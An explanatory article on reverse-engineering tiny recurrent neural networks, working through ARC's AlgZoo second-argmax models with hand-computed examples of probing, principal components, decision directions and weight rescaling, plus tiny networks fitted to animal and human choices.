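# How to reverse-engineer tiny recurrent neural networks, and what the results prove

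## Tiny recurrent networks and what counts as explaining one

A recurrent neural network is a program that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers forward from each step to the next. These numbers are the activations of the network's neurons, and the list is called the hidden state. It contains everything the network retains about earlier items. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines how these numbers change. It adjusts the network's weights, the constants that multiply its inputs and activations, until the answers are right often enough, but it doesn't produce a description of how the network works.

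Reverse-engineering is the attempt to recover that description, and people have tried it on recurrent networks for decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Jeffrey Elman tracked the hidden state of a simple recurrent network word by word as early as 1991. A tiny recurrent network has between a handful and a few hundred neurons and does one narrow job, such as counting or finding the second-largest number in a list. The smallest have so few weights that all of them fit on a page, but this helps less than one might expect.

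### How the network computes

The simplest design has three matrices of weights. The input-to-hidden matrix W_hi holds one weight per neuron and multiplies the incoming number x. The hidden-to-hidden matrix W_hh holds one weight for every ordered pair of neurons and multiplies the current hidden state h. Together they produce the next hidden state h':

h' = ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative entry with zero and leaves the rest alone. The hidden state starts as all zeros, and the same two matrices apply at every step. After the last item, the hidden-to-output matrix W_oh, called the readout, turns the final hidden state into one score per possible answer:

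logits = W_oh h

These scores are the logits, and the network's answer is the option with the largest logit. This is essentially the network that Elman popularised. *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets* (2015) gives the same update with a general nonlinear function in place of ReLU.

The most common task below is 2nd argmax, which is to give the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, counting from 0. For (0.2, 1.4, −0.6, 0.9), the answer is 3. The network receives each number only once, so its hidden state has to hold information about both the largest and second-largest numbers so far, including their positions. The largest matters because a later, larger number would make it the second largest.

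At any step, each neuron in these ReLU networks is either on (its activation is positive) or off (ReLU has set it to zero). The activation pattern is the record of which neurons are on and which are off. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is a linear function of its input. The network is nonlinear only because the pattern changes from one input to another.

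Other recurrent networks use different updates. A tanh network replaces ReLU with a smooth S-shaped curve that keeps every activation between −1 and 1, so no range of inputs holds a neuron at exactly zero. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) network computes extra numbers between 0 and 1, called gates, which control how much of the old state is kept at each step. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network carries a second list of numbers alongside the hidden state, with gates that control what enters the list, what stays and what comes out. *DeepBase* (2018) says such elaborate updates are used because they make training more stable.

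### A network with two neurons

The smallest useful example solves 2nd argmax on two numbers, where the second largest is just the smaller. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote its weights by hand after analysing a trained network of the same size, and Jacob Hilton, in *AlgZoo*, published them in January 2026:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
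|---|---|---|
| W_hi | 1 | −1 |
| W_hh | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| W_oh | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

For the input (0.5, −0.3), the old state is zero at the first step, so only W_hi matters. The two neurons receive 0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU leaves (0.5, 0). At the second step, W_hh turns (0.5, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5), and W_hi times −0.3 adds (−0.3, 0.3). The sum is (−0.8, 0.8), which ReLU cuts to (0, 0.8). The readout gives logits of (−0.8, 0.8). Position 1 has the larger logit, which is correct because −0.3 is the smaller number.

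The general argument takes a few lines. Call the two inputs x0 and x1. After the first step neuron 0 holds x0 if x0 is positive, and zero otherwise; neuron 1 holds −x0 if x0 is negative, and zero otherwise. A ReLU neuron cannot hold a negative number, so the network needs this pair to store a number of either sign, and x0 is always the first activation minus the second. W_hh computes exactly that difference and sends −x0 to neuron 0 and +x0 to neuron 1. Once the second input comes in, neuron 0 holds x1 − x0 if that is positive and neuron 1 holds x0 − x1 if that is positive. The readout subtracts one from the other, so the logits are

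(x1 − x0, x0 − x1)

The logit for position 0 is larger exactly when x0 is smaller than x1, which is when position 0 is the right answer. So the network is correct for every pair of unequal numbers. (Equal numbers give two zero logits and no answer, but the task has no answer there either.)

The ReLUs affect the hidden state, but they cancel out of this formula, so the logits are a linear function of the inputs. This is peculiar to length two. With three numbers, a linear formula would have to choose position 1 for both (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A linear formula that favours position 1 at two points also favours it halfway between them, at (2, 1, 1.5), where the right answer is position 2. From length three onwards, the network therefore needs the on-off behaviour of its neurons to solve the task.

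A network like this is useful mainly because we know exactly how it works. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend hand-written networks because a researcher can run an interpretability method on one and check the result against the known answer. Hand-written weights are unrealistically clean, however. Training is more likely to produce weights like −0.93 and 1.07 than −1 and 1.

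### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (individual weights). It has four families, one for each task listed in candle-mi, an independent software library that can load the collection. Three families are recurrent networks, which find the position of the second-largest number, find the position of the median, or output the median itself. The fourth finds the longest cycle in a permutation and uses small transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

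ARC has spent most of its effort on 2nd argmax. M(d,n) is the trained ReLU network with d neurons for sequences of n numbers. Its matrix W_hi has d entries, W_hh has d × d, and W_oh has n × d, since each of the n positions needs a weight for every neuron. The network has no other parameters, so the total is d + d² + nd. For M(16,10), that is 16 + 256 + 160 = 432.

ARC trained each network to give the correct position the largest logit, and measured accuracy on sequences of independent draws from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It has studied three of the networks closely:

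| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| M(2,2) | 10 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | 50% |
| M(4,3) | 32 | 98.5% | 33% |
| M(16,10) | 432 | 95.3% | 10% |

M(2,2) is the trained counterpart of the two-neuron example, and ARC can derive its error rate from its weights. ARC believes that it more or less fully understands M(4,3) too. It has not succeeded with M(16,10), the next model up on which it has spent substantial effort, partly because a small number of parameters can still produce an enormous number of cases. Sixteen neurons over ten steps make 160 on-off switches, which allows up to 2^160 activation patterns, a number with 49 digits. Many of those patterns can never occur, but the rest are still too numerous to check one at a time.

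ARC studies networks this small because it thinks the field has put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Large language models, with their billions of parameters, can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model completely should expect to understand a 432-parameter network first. ARC thinks that has to become pretty easy before the larger goal is realistic. It suspects that the field has neglected small networks partly because people are confused about what an explanation is.

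The argument works best as a warning. Failure on M(16,10) casts doubt on any promise of a complete account of a language model, but success would give much less reason to think the methods would carry over. Sharkey and colleagues point out that work on toy models in general can favour methods that never transfer to the systems that matter for safety, and can produce true statements about a network's structure that have no practical use. The argument also doesn't apply to researchers who want less than a complete account, such as a reliable detector of one bad behaviour.

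AlgZoo's networks are also small compared with those in other published work on small networks, which commonly have 20 to 200 neurons. *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (2015) mentions networks with "just 40 and 100 units" for counting and memorisation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ReLU update as AlgZoo, with 50, 150 or 200 neurons. Its main networks have 150 neurons, 100 inputs and 3 outputs, for a total of 37,950 weights, almost 90 times as many as M(16,10). The tanh network in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025), which adds two numbers modulo 113, has 256 neurons.

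*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) uses GRU networks of one to four neurons to predict the choices of individual animals, though even one or two GRU neurons take 40 to 80 parameters. Size affects which methods are practical. Torre and colleagues first studied how the hidden state moved as a whole, then worked down to single neurons, whereas with M(2,2) one can start from the weights.

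### Four strengths of claim

The statement that a recurrent network "keeps track of the largest number so far" could mean that this number can be read from the hidden state, that the network uses the number, that the network follows a particular algorithm that involves the number, or that this account explains the network's whole performance. Each of these claims is stronger than the one before it and needs different evidence.

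Reading a variable from the hidden state requires only a formula that computes it from the activations. Researchers usually find one by training a probe, a simple model that predicts the variable from the hidden state. In the two-neuron network after the first step, the difference between the two activations is x0, and their sum is the absolute value of x0. Both formulas are exact for every input, so a probe for either value would get a perfect score.

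But the network uses only the difference between the two neurons. Adding 0.2 to both changes the state in the worked example from (0.5, 0) to (0.7, 0.2), but the next step still produces (0, 0.8) because the difference is unchanged and the update discards the sum. A researcher who stopped at the probe could easily report that the network works with the size of its first input, because the probe reads that size perfectly. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so probe results should count as hypotheses.

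To show use, a researcher has to intervene by changing part of the hidden state and checking whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues call a group of components necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour with everything else neutralised. However, interventions can create off-distribution states, which ordinary inputs never produce. In the example, (0.7, 0.2) is such a state because no ordinary input turns both neurons on at once. The algebra guarantees that the test is fair here, but there may be no such guarantee in a trained network with 16 neurons.

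A proposed algorithm can be wrong even if one of its variables affects the network's answer. Suppose a network reports the position of the smaller of two numbers. It could subtract the first from the second and answer by the sign of the result, or it could store the larger and smaller numbers with their positions and report the position of the smaller. Both procedures give the same answer on every input, so we can't tell from the network's answers which one it uses.

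The hidden state can help show whether the network subtracts the two numbers or stores them both. The inputs (0.5, −0.3) and (0.9, 0.1) both end in the state (0, 0.8), although the larger number is 0.5 in one case and 0.9 in the other. The final state therefore preserves the difference between the numbers but not the numbers themselves, which fits subtraction and rules out storing both. Supporting a claim about an algorithm thus requires predictions about intermediate states, and preferably about what happens after someone alters them. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have often skipped this step and presented a plausible hypothesis as a conclusion.

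Even a correct algorithm may leave much of a network's performance unexplained. The derivation for the two-neuron network covers every input, but M(16,10) gives a wrong answer on about one sequence in 21. "It finds the second-largest number" implies 100% accuracy, so it is false as a complete account, which would also have to explain the failures. Published explanations of larger networks are seldom close to complete. In a survey mainly about transformers, Barez and colleagues say that a circuit (a group of connected components) typically explains 60 to 80% of behavioural variance.

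ARC's standard for a complete explanation is a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights without measuring it on sample inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a person, provided an algorithm can use it to estimate the accuracy. Most interpretability researchers want an explanation a person can follow, and accept that it will be partial. One short derivation meets both standards for the two-neuron network. For M(16,10), ARC has a readable account of several neurons but hasn't derived the network's 95.3% accuracy from its weights.

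## Recording the hidden state and projecting it onto decision directions

Anyone with a copy of a recurrent network can run it on any sequence and save every activation at every step. Researchers usually start by plotting each neuron's activations on simple inputs. They then fit the activations to quantities the network might be tracking, and project the hidden state onto a few directions to plot it. Two readers of ARC's AlgZoo post tried this on M(16,10) and described their results in the comments. They made progress but said that much was still unexplained.

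### Controlled inputs

In a random sequence, all ten numbers change the hidden state and their effects overlap, so it is better to start with a controlled input, which removes most of the overlap. The simplest kind has a single nonzero number. The network's impulse response is the activations that follow this number while the network receives only zeros.

In the two-neuron example network, the sequence (1, 0) gives the state (1, 0) after the first step. At the second step, W_hh turns this into (−1, 1), and ReLU leaves (0, 1). The sequence (0, 1) ends in the state (1, 0) instead. So a 1 ends up in neuron 1 if it arrived first and in neuron 0 if it arrived last. The input doesn't encode position, but a number's effect on the state changes with each later step, and the readout can use that change to output a position.

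Two runs are enough to collect every impulse response of an AlgZoo ReLU network. These networks have no constant terms, so doubling the input doubles every activation, and the hidden state stays at zero until the first nonzero number arrives. One run with a 1 at position 0 therefore gives the response to a positive number of any size at any position. Negative numbers need a second run, with a -1 at position 0, because ReLU treats them differently.

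Martin Keane, one of the two readers, looked at M(16,10)'s impulse responses by zeroing everything except the largest number. Keane also tried keeping the two largest numbers and zeroing the other eight, which raised the accuracy from 95.3% to 100%. The right answer usually stays the same after this change, since it depends only on the two largest numbers. (The exception is when fewer than two of the ten are positive, which happens in about 1% of Gaussian sequences. The zeros then outrank the second largest.)

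The jump to 100% suggests that the network's mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers. Controlled inputs made the mechanism much easier to see, according to Keane, but they did so by removing the cases in which it fails. An account based on these inputs could correctly describe how the network succeeds without explaining its errors.

Even the record of which neurons are off can be informative. Keane looked at which neurons ReLU set to zero in a group that seemed to compare numbers. When the maximum came before the second maximum, each possible gap between the two switched off a different set of neurons, so the set identified the gap. When the second maximum came first, the maximum switched off the whole group when it arrived, so the pattern no longer identified the gap.

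### Fitting activations to variables

Whether a plot of a neuron's activation shows a clear pattern can depend on the variable on the horizontal axis. At the end of a run, the activation of neuron 0 in the two-neuron network forms a shapeless cloud when plotted against the first input, x0, but a ramp when plotted against x1 − x0. The ramp is zero for negative values and rises with slope 1 for positive ones. Someone who doesn't know the right variable has to propose candidates and fit the activations to them.

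The other reader did this for neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 of M(16,10), using the largest number so far, M_t, and the second largest so far, S_t. The fit was to W_hh h, which is what each neuron receives from the hidden state before the network adds the new number and applies ReLU. For neuron n, the formula was

(W_hh h)_n ≈ a_n(δ) · M_t + b_n(δ) · max(S_t, 0)

Here δ is the number of steps since the maximum arrived, and the coefficients a and b depend on δ. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variance in the values it was meant to predict (R² = 0.992), though for some subsets this was nearer 95%.

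ARC's reading of the weights suggests why the coefficients should depend on δ. Neuron 6 receives from the hidden state roughly the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent one (or zero, if that is larger). Leaving out the most recent number changes the maximum only when that number is itself the maximum, so neuron 6 should follow M_t except when δ is 0, when it should switch to max(S_t, 0), where S_t is the second maximum. Neuron 1 leaves out the number before the most recent one, so it should switch when δ is 1. Neuron 7 leaves out nothing and should follow M_t throughout, which agrees with Keane's observation that it makes a fairly pure comparison with the running maximum. ARC's post gives no such formula for neuron 8, so the fit adds new information there.

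The reader who made the fit acknowledged only partly understanding how the weights produce this behaviour. The fit also didn't cover most of the other neurons or show how the network keeps track of the position of the second maximum, which is the answer it has to give. The R-squared of 0.992 measures how well two variables predict the input to four neurons, not how much of the task those variables explain.

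The formula also isn't especially compact. If every δ from 0 to 8 has its own pair of coefficients, the formula needs 72 fitted numbers for the four neurons, while only 68 weights feed those neurons. But the formula describes the neurons in terms of the task, which the 68 weights don't do by themselves.

Neuroscientists often use regression to find the directions onto which they project neural activity. In targeted dimensionality reduction, as *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* describes it, they regress each neuron's activity at each moment on the task variables. The coefficients for one variable, one per neuron, define a direction in hidden-state space. Projecting the activity onto that direction shows how strongly the population encodes the variable over time. The study applied this method to 40 trained recurrent networks and to recordings from the brains of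 two monkeys.

Like probes, these projections can pick up variables that don't affect the answer. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) examined networks of 50 neurons that judged either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Earlier projections of brain recordings and similar networks had shown the irrelevant feature almost as strongly as the relevant one, which seemed to rule out the simple theory that the cue makes the network inhibit the irrelevant feature.

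Langdon and Engel instead fitted a small circuit of eight interacting nodes, and required it to reproduce both the large network's activity and its choices. The circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in the activity, and its cue nodes did inhibit the irrelevant feature. A good fit can't establish a mechanism, so they also altered the large network's connections and confirmed the effects the small circuit predicted. They concluded that methods which ignore interactions between variables are biased towards representations that don't matter for behaviour.

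### Principal components

Principal component analysis needs no candidate variables. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) defines the first principal component as the unit-length direction along which the data vary most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. To apply the method to a recurrent network, a researcher records hidden states from many runs, subtracts their average, computes the components, and plots each state's dot product with the first two or three.

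On Gaussian inputs, the largest principal component of the two-neuron network's final states is the useful one. It lies along (1, −1) and holds 73% of the variance, and the projection onto it is proportional to x1 − x0, the quantity needed for the network's output. The second component lies along (1, 1), holds the other 27%, and carries the absolute difference between the inputs, which the readout does not use.

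This success is fragile because, in a ReLU network, the share of variance along a direction depends partly on the neurons' scales, which can change without affecting the network's output. Suppose someone multiplies all the weights into neuron 0 by 10 and divides all the weights out of it by 10. (The neuron's connection to itself is both, so it doesn't change.) The network gives the same logits as before on every input, but neuron 0's activations are ten times as large. The first component now holds 99% of the variance and points almost exactly along neuron 0. That neuron is off whenever x0 is larger than x1, so a plot of the component would be nearly flat for half of all inputs.

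The problem is more than a matter of units, because the largest components of a trained network's activity can be almost useless for reconstructing its output. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2024) trained two networks, the first with small readout weights and the second with large ones, to produce a pair of outputs that trace a circle, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a cue. Both learned the task, and both had fairly simple activity, with four components holding 90% of the variance in the first network and five in the second. The top two components reconstructed the first network's output with an R-squared of 0.99, but the second's with an R-squared of only 0.005. The second network needed eight components to get above 0.9.

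A plot of the second network's two largest components would be misleading. These components rotate in the same direction for both cues, although the outputs rotate in opposite directions, so a reader could conclude that the network barely distinguishes the cues. The network does distinguish them, but in components with little variance.

Schuessler and colleagues traced the difference to the size of the readout. The size of an output is the product of the size of the readout weights, the size of the activity, and the correlation between them. The activity can't become very small if the network is to stay stable under noise, so large readout weights require a low correlation. The researchers found the same relationship across five tasks. Anyone reading a computation from the largest components should therefore first check whether those components can reproduce the output.

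Variance is an equally unreliable guide to the weights. In 2022, Krause, Cook and colleagues, in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, studied networks of 100 tanh neurons on two tasks. One task was to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected, and the other was to generate a sine wave. The activity was simple, with more than 95% of its variance in fewer than ten directions. The hidden-to-hidden matrix wasn't. A standard decomposition splits such a matrix into 100 simple parts, ordered by size, and Krause and colleagues call the directions of these parts high-variance dimensions. (They describe the weights, whereas the principal components above describe the activity.)

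Rebuilding an example network from the largest parts of its matrix required 88 of the 100 parts to recover its original performance on the first task. For the second task, the figure was 86. Adding parts did not improve performance steadily. In one network, adding a 61st part made the runs for one choice end in the wrong answer, because a small change early in the run altered everything that followed.

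Krause and colleagues looked instead for operative dimensions, the directions whose removal from the matrix most changes the network's next state. They measured this change at more than 100 hidden states spread along the network's average paths. If r is the vector of activations and W is the matrix, the network's recurrent input is W r. Removing a direction a of unit length from the matrix's output subtracts a(a · W r) from that input, and the subtracted part is largest when a points along W r. So each sampled state contributes its recurrent input, and the operative dimensions are the main directions among those inputs.

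With these, 15 dimensions were enough for the first task and 29 for the second, while a version that works on the matrix's input side needed 27 and 41. Much of the matrix is therefore irrelevant to the task, however large its entries, because it concerns hidden states the network doesn't visit.

The result depends heavily on the choice of states. When Krause and colleagues picked states at random rather than along the network's paths, the same number of dimensions performed much worse. They also note that an average path can cross regions that no individual run enters. The definition of an operative dimension refers only to the next hidden state, so such a dimension may have nothing to do with choosing between answers.

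### Decision directions

The readout provides directions that do concern the answer. Since each logit is the dot product of one row of W_oh with the final hidden state h, the difference between two logits is

logit_j − logit_i = (row j − row i) · h

The vector in brackets is the decision direction for j against i. Moving the final state along it raises the score of j relative to i, and moving at right angles to it doesn't change the difference between the two scores. Unlike a projection onto a principal component, this projection stays the same when a neuron is rescaled, because the readout weights change to compensate.

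Ten possible answers make 45 pairs, but the pairs' directions aren't independent. For instance, the direction for 7 against 3 is the direction for 7 against 0 minus the direction for 3 against 0. All 45 are combinations of nine, so they span at most nine of M(16,10)'s 16 dimensions. The final state can change in the other seven or more without affecting the answer. At earlier steps, though, W_hh can carry a change in those dimensions into ones that do affect the answer.

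For the two-neuron network, the direction for position 1 against position 0 is (−1, 1) − (1, −1) = (−2, 2). A positive projection favours position 1. The earlier example (0.5, −0.3) ends in the state (0, 0.8), so its final projection is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which favours position 1. After the first number, the state is (0.5, 0) and the projection is −2 × 0.5 = −1, which favours position 0.

The early projection only shows what answer the network would give if someone applied the readout at that point, which the network never does. It is therefore not evidence that the network first chooses position 0 and then switches. After one number, the projection is always −2 times x0, so it points to position 0 whenever the first number is positive. But a positive first number is probably the larger of the two, which makes position 1 the better guess. Over Gaussian pairs, the sign of the early projection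 matches the final answer only 25% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The repair is to ask which direction at the earlier step becomes the decision direction at the end. At the last step of the example, neuron 0 is off and neuron 1 is on. A neuron that is off passes nothing forward, so its entry in (−2, 2) drops out, which leaves (0, 2). Each remaining entry then multiplies the corresponding row of W_hh:

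0 × (−1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1) = (2, −2)

This is the opposite of the original direction. Projecting the earlier state (0.5, 0) onto it gives 1.0. The second number also makes its own contribution through W_hi, which is 2 × (−1) × (−0.3) = 0.6. The two add up to 1.6, exactly the final projection. In a longer network, the same operation carries a direction back from any step to the one before:

q_t = W_hhᵀ D_(t+1) q_(t+1)

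Here q is the direction, the superscript T swaps the matrix's rows and columns, and the matrix D keeps the entries of neurons that are on and zeroes the rest. The sign of the corrected projection after the first number matches the final answer on 75% of Gaussian pairs. No method could do better on average without the second number.

In the two-neuron network, the corrected direction is (2, −2) whichever neuron is on at the end. In M(16,10), however, later activation patterns depend on numbers the network hasn't read yet, so the same hidden state at step four can have different corrected directions depending on which numbers follow. Carrying a direction back therefore accounts for a finished run by dividing the final difference between two logits into ten contributions, one from each number. This division is exact for that run and for nearby inputs that leave the activation pattern unchanged.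 Keane chained the same kind of step-by-step linear map to study M(16,10)'s dynamics.

### A spiral and an offset in M(16,10)

Projecting the hidden state suggested that M(16,10) uses one mechanism whether the maximum comes before or after the second maximum, and that the two cases differ by a correction. This is simpler than what Keane first thought, which was that the model encoded its answer in two different ways, one for each order.

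The shared part is a spiral, and Keane found that the main spiral had the same shape in both orders. The projected hidden state turns about a centre over time, so its angle reflects how long ago a number arrived. The readout converts this angle into logits for the positions. If the readout's rows point in ten different directions around a circle, the row closest in direction to the state produces the highest logit, so a few dimensions can distinguish ten answers.

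But the spiral alone can't settle which of two positions to report. Suppose the two largest numbers are at positions 3 and 7. If the larger one is at 3, the right answer is 7, and if it is at 7, the right answer is 3. The final hidden states in these two cases are very similar, and Keane described the difference between them with a formula:

h_forward = h_reverse + f(m) − f(s)

"Forward" means that the maximum comes first, m and s are the two positions, and f assigns a vector to each position. In the example, the offset is f(3) − f(7). When the network projects this offset through the readout, the logit for position 3 falls and the logit for position 7 rises. In the reverse order, the offset's sign flips, which reverses the effect. The formula needs only ten vectors to account for the difference between the two orders at all 45 pairs of positions.

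The offset is about a quarter the size of the main spiral. It is roughly two-dimensional, also traces an approximate spiral, and mostly occupies the same part of hidden-state space. Its first principal component lines up with the main spiral's second, with a cosine of 0.92 (about 23 degrees). Its second component lines up much more loosely with the main spiral's first, with a cosine of 0.67 (about 48 degrees). Position by position, the two curves have a correlation of 0.04, which Keane took to mean that they carry separate information.

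A spiral in a plot of principal components is weak evidence by itself. Dyer and Kording warn that such methods optimise particular statistical features of the data, so a pattern that looks simple and intuitive can still mislead. Keane's account is stronger because it connects both curves to the logits, which gives a testable prediction of which position's score should go up and which should go down.

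This account is still a description of recorded states. Keane measured the cosines and correlations instead of deriving them from the weights. The account covers the maximum and second maximum but leaves out the interference from the other eight numbers, which seems to cause the errors. It is a good hypothesis about how M(16,10) gets answers right, but it doesn't estimate the model's error rate.

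### Plotting a choice against its change

Projecting the hidden state onto the decision direction at every step is safer when the network has to answer at every step, as the tiny networks that Ji-An and colleagues trained to predict the choices of animals and people do. In the simplest tasks, the subject repeatedly chooses between two actions, A1 and A2, and sometimes receives a reward. After each trial, the network gives a probability for each action on the next trial. The choice logit, L = log(P(A1)/P(A2)), is the difference between the network's scores for the two actions, so it is the projection of the hidden state onto the decision direction.

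If the network has only one neuron, L fully specifies its state. Ji-An and colleagues plotted each trial as a point, with the current L on the horizontal axis and the change in L after the trial on the vertical axis. They coloured the points by action and reward, which gives four curves for a task with two actions and a reward that is present or absent. Together the curves describe the network's whole strategy, since they give the next preference for every current preference, action and reward.

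Two standard theories of learning produce visibly different curves. In model-free reinforcement learning, the subject keeps a value for each action and moves it towards the rewards received. In Bayesian inference, the subject estimates the probability that each action is currently the better one. After an unrewarded choice, the preference moves towards indifference under model-free learning, whereas under Bayesian inference it changes as if the other action had been rewarded. When an action the subject strongly disfavours is rewarded, the preference changes a lot under model-free learning but only a little under Bayesian inference.

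Ji-An and colleagues applied this to two monkeys that completed a total of 15,500 trials. One action was rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these probabilities swapped partway through each block of trials. For one monkey, the one-neuron network's curves looked much more like reinforcement learning, with unrewarded trials pulling the preference towards indifference. The curves also had features that none of the standard models included. For example, some bent where the models' curves were straight, which means the rate of learning depended on the monkey's current preference.

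Ji-An and colleagues compared these small networks with more than 30 standard models, and the networks predicted better on every animal dataset. The best predictions came from networks with two neurons for the monkeys and four for 17 mice on a harder task. On three human tasks with between 918 and 1,961 participants each, networks with 5 to 20 neurons fitted best, although those with two to four still beat standard models with the same number of changing variables.

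The networks also need between 500 and 3,000 trials per subject before they outperform the standard models. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this number by training a large network on all subjects and then training a tiny one to imitate its predictions for a single subject. In the mouse task, this cut the requirement from 3,000 trials to 350.

Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*, used a similar projection to measure how much people value rewards. They fitted a two-neuron network to each of 641 people who chose between two slot machines. Each network had one neuron per machine, so the choice logit was one activation minus the other. For each reward size, they found the state the network settles into if the same choice keeps producing that reward, and projected that state onto the logit. The resulting curve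 shows how preference grows with reward. The fitted curves varied in shape from person to person, whereas a simple reinforcement-learning model would give a straight line.

With two neurons, however, the logit no longer determines the state. Two states can give the same probabilities now but lead to different choices later. Ji-An and colleagues therefore plotted both activations, with an arrow from each state to the next. In the two-neuron network for a monkey, the arrows showed that after an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen action drifted towards the value of the other action, rather than towards zero as is usually assumed. The plot describes the network, which is only a model of the monkey, so this rule needed a separate test. When they added it to an ordinary reinforcement-learning model, the model outperformed the version with the usual rule and came close to the network's predictions.

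Networks with more than two neurons are harder to plot, so for those Ji-An and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts the change in preference from the current preferences. The simpler plot can still show that one projection isn't enough. They drew it for a larger network they had trained to earn rewards itself in a two-stage choice task. The curves resembled those of Bayesian inference, but for a single type of trial the points fell on several parallel lines instead of one. The same logit was followed by different changes because the network's hidden state also held information about earlier inputs that the logit didn't show.

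## Working out a ten-parameter network exactly from its weights

M(2,2) gets about one pair of numbers in 13,000 wrong. ARC derived this rate from the network's ten weights, though running the network on enough random pairs would also give an estimate. The derivation uses little more than school algebra and also shows which pairs the network gets wrong.

The worked numbers below belong to an invented network whose weights have the same signs and fall in the same ranges as those of M(2,2). They are less finely tuned, which makes the network's mistakes large enough to see:

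| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| W_hi | 2 | −0.5 |
| W_hh | −0.81, 5 | 0.3, −0.74 |
| W_oh | 0.5, −2 | −0.5, 2 |

### Rescaling the neurons

The two neurons work on different scales, so the sizes of the weights in W_hh, which range from 0.3 to 5, don't show which connections are strongest. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by any positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the logits unchanged, as with the factor of 10 in the discussion of principal components.

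Each weight between two different neurons is outgoing for one and incoming for the other, so both neurons' factors apply to it. Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, give the full rule. If neuron j has the factor α_j, and W_hh[j,k] is the weight from neuron k to neuron j, then

W_hi[j] becomes α_j · W_hi[j]

W_hh[j,k] becomes (α_j / α_k) · W_hh[j,k]

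W_oh[i,k] becomes W_oh[i,k] / α_k

They also proved that every rescaling of this kind has this form. The network uses the same matrices at every step, so each neuron must keep the same scale throughout.

To bring the invented network's input weights to +1 and −1, neuron 0 needs a factor of 1/2 and neuron 1 a factor of 2. The weight of 5 runs from neuron 1 to neuron 0, so it shrinks by a factor of four to 1.25. The weight of 0.3 runs the other way and grows to 1.2. The neurons' connections to themselves don't change. The result is:

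| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| W_hi | 1 | −1 |
| W_hh | −0.81, 1.25 | 1.2, −0.74 |
| W_oh | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

For the input (0.5, −0.3), the original network ends in the state (0, 0.45) and the rescaled one in (0, 0.9). Both give logits of (−0.9, 0.9). The two connections between the neurons are about equally strong.

The factors have to be positive because ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Rescaling can therefore normalize the sizes of the input weights but can't change their signs. Like the two-neuron example, M(2,2) has one positive and one negative input weight, so it can store a first number of either sign.

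The two versions compute the same function but would not have trained in the same way. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that in feedforward networks, rescaling a neuron changes how fast its incoming weights change direction relative to its outgoing ones. Neyshabur and colleagues designed a training algorithm that rescaling doesn't affect, and found that ReLU recurrent networks trained significantly better with it. ARC also used a small amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours some scales over others. So the rescaled weights are a poor guide to how M(2,2) learned, even though they help explain what it computes.

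### Reading the signs and sizes

After rescaling M(2,2), ARC found that each neuron's connection to itself lies between −1 and 0, while its connection to the other neuron is at least 1. In the readout, neuron 0 raises the logit for position 0 and lowers the one for position 1, and neuron 1 does the opposite.

Call the rows of W_hh (−p, q) and (r, −s), so that p and s are at most 1, and q and r are at least 1. The answer depends only on Δ, the logit for position 1 minus the logit for position 0. The readout therefore reduces to two positive numbers, A and B:

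Δ = B · (neuron 1) − A · (neuron 0)

A is the difference between the two readout weights of neuron 0, and B is the same difference for neuron 1. Both are 2 in the invented network. The network answers "position 1" when Δ is positive, which should happen exactly when x1 is smaller than x0. Doubling both A and B wouldn't change any answer, so only their ratio matters. The ten weights therefore affect the network's answers only through five numbers: p, q, r, s and A/B.

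The signs of the weights show roughly how the network works. If the first number, x0, is positive, neuron 0 stores it. At the next step, the recurrent weights W_hh lower neuron 0 by p·x0 and raise neuron 1 by r·x0, while the second number, x1, raises neuron 0 and lowers neuron 1. Neuron 0 ends with x1 − p·x0 and neuron 1 with r·x0 − x1, or with zero if these are negative. These are slightly skewed versions of the comparison that the two-neuron example network makes exactly.

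### Six regions

Scaling both inputs by the same positive number scales every activation equally, so it never changes which neurons are on. In the plane with axes x0 and x1, the activation pattern can therefore change only where you cross a ray from the origin. Between neighbouring rays, Δ is a linear function of the inputs.

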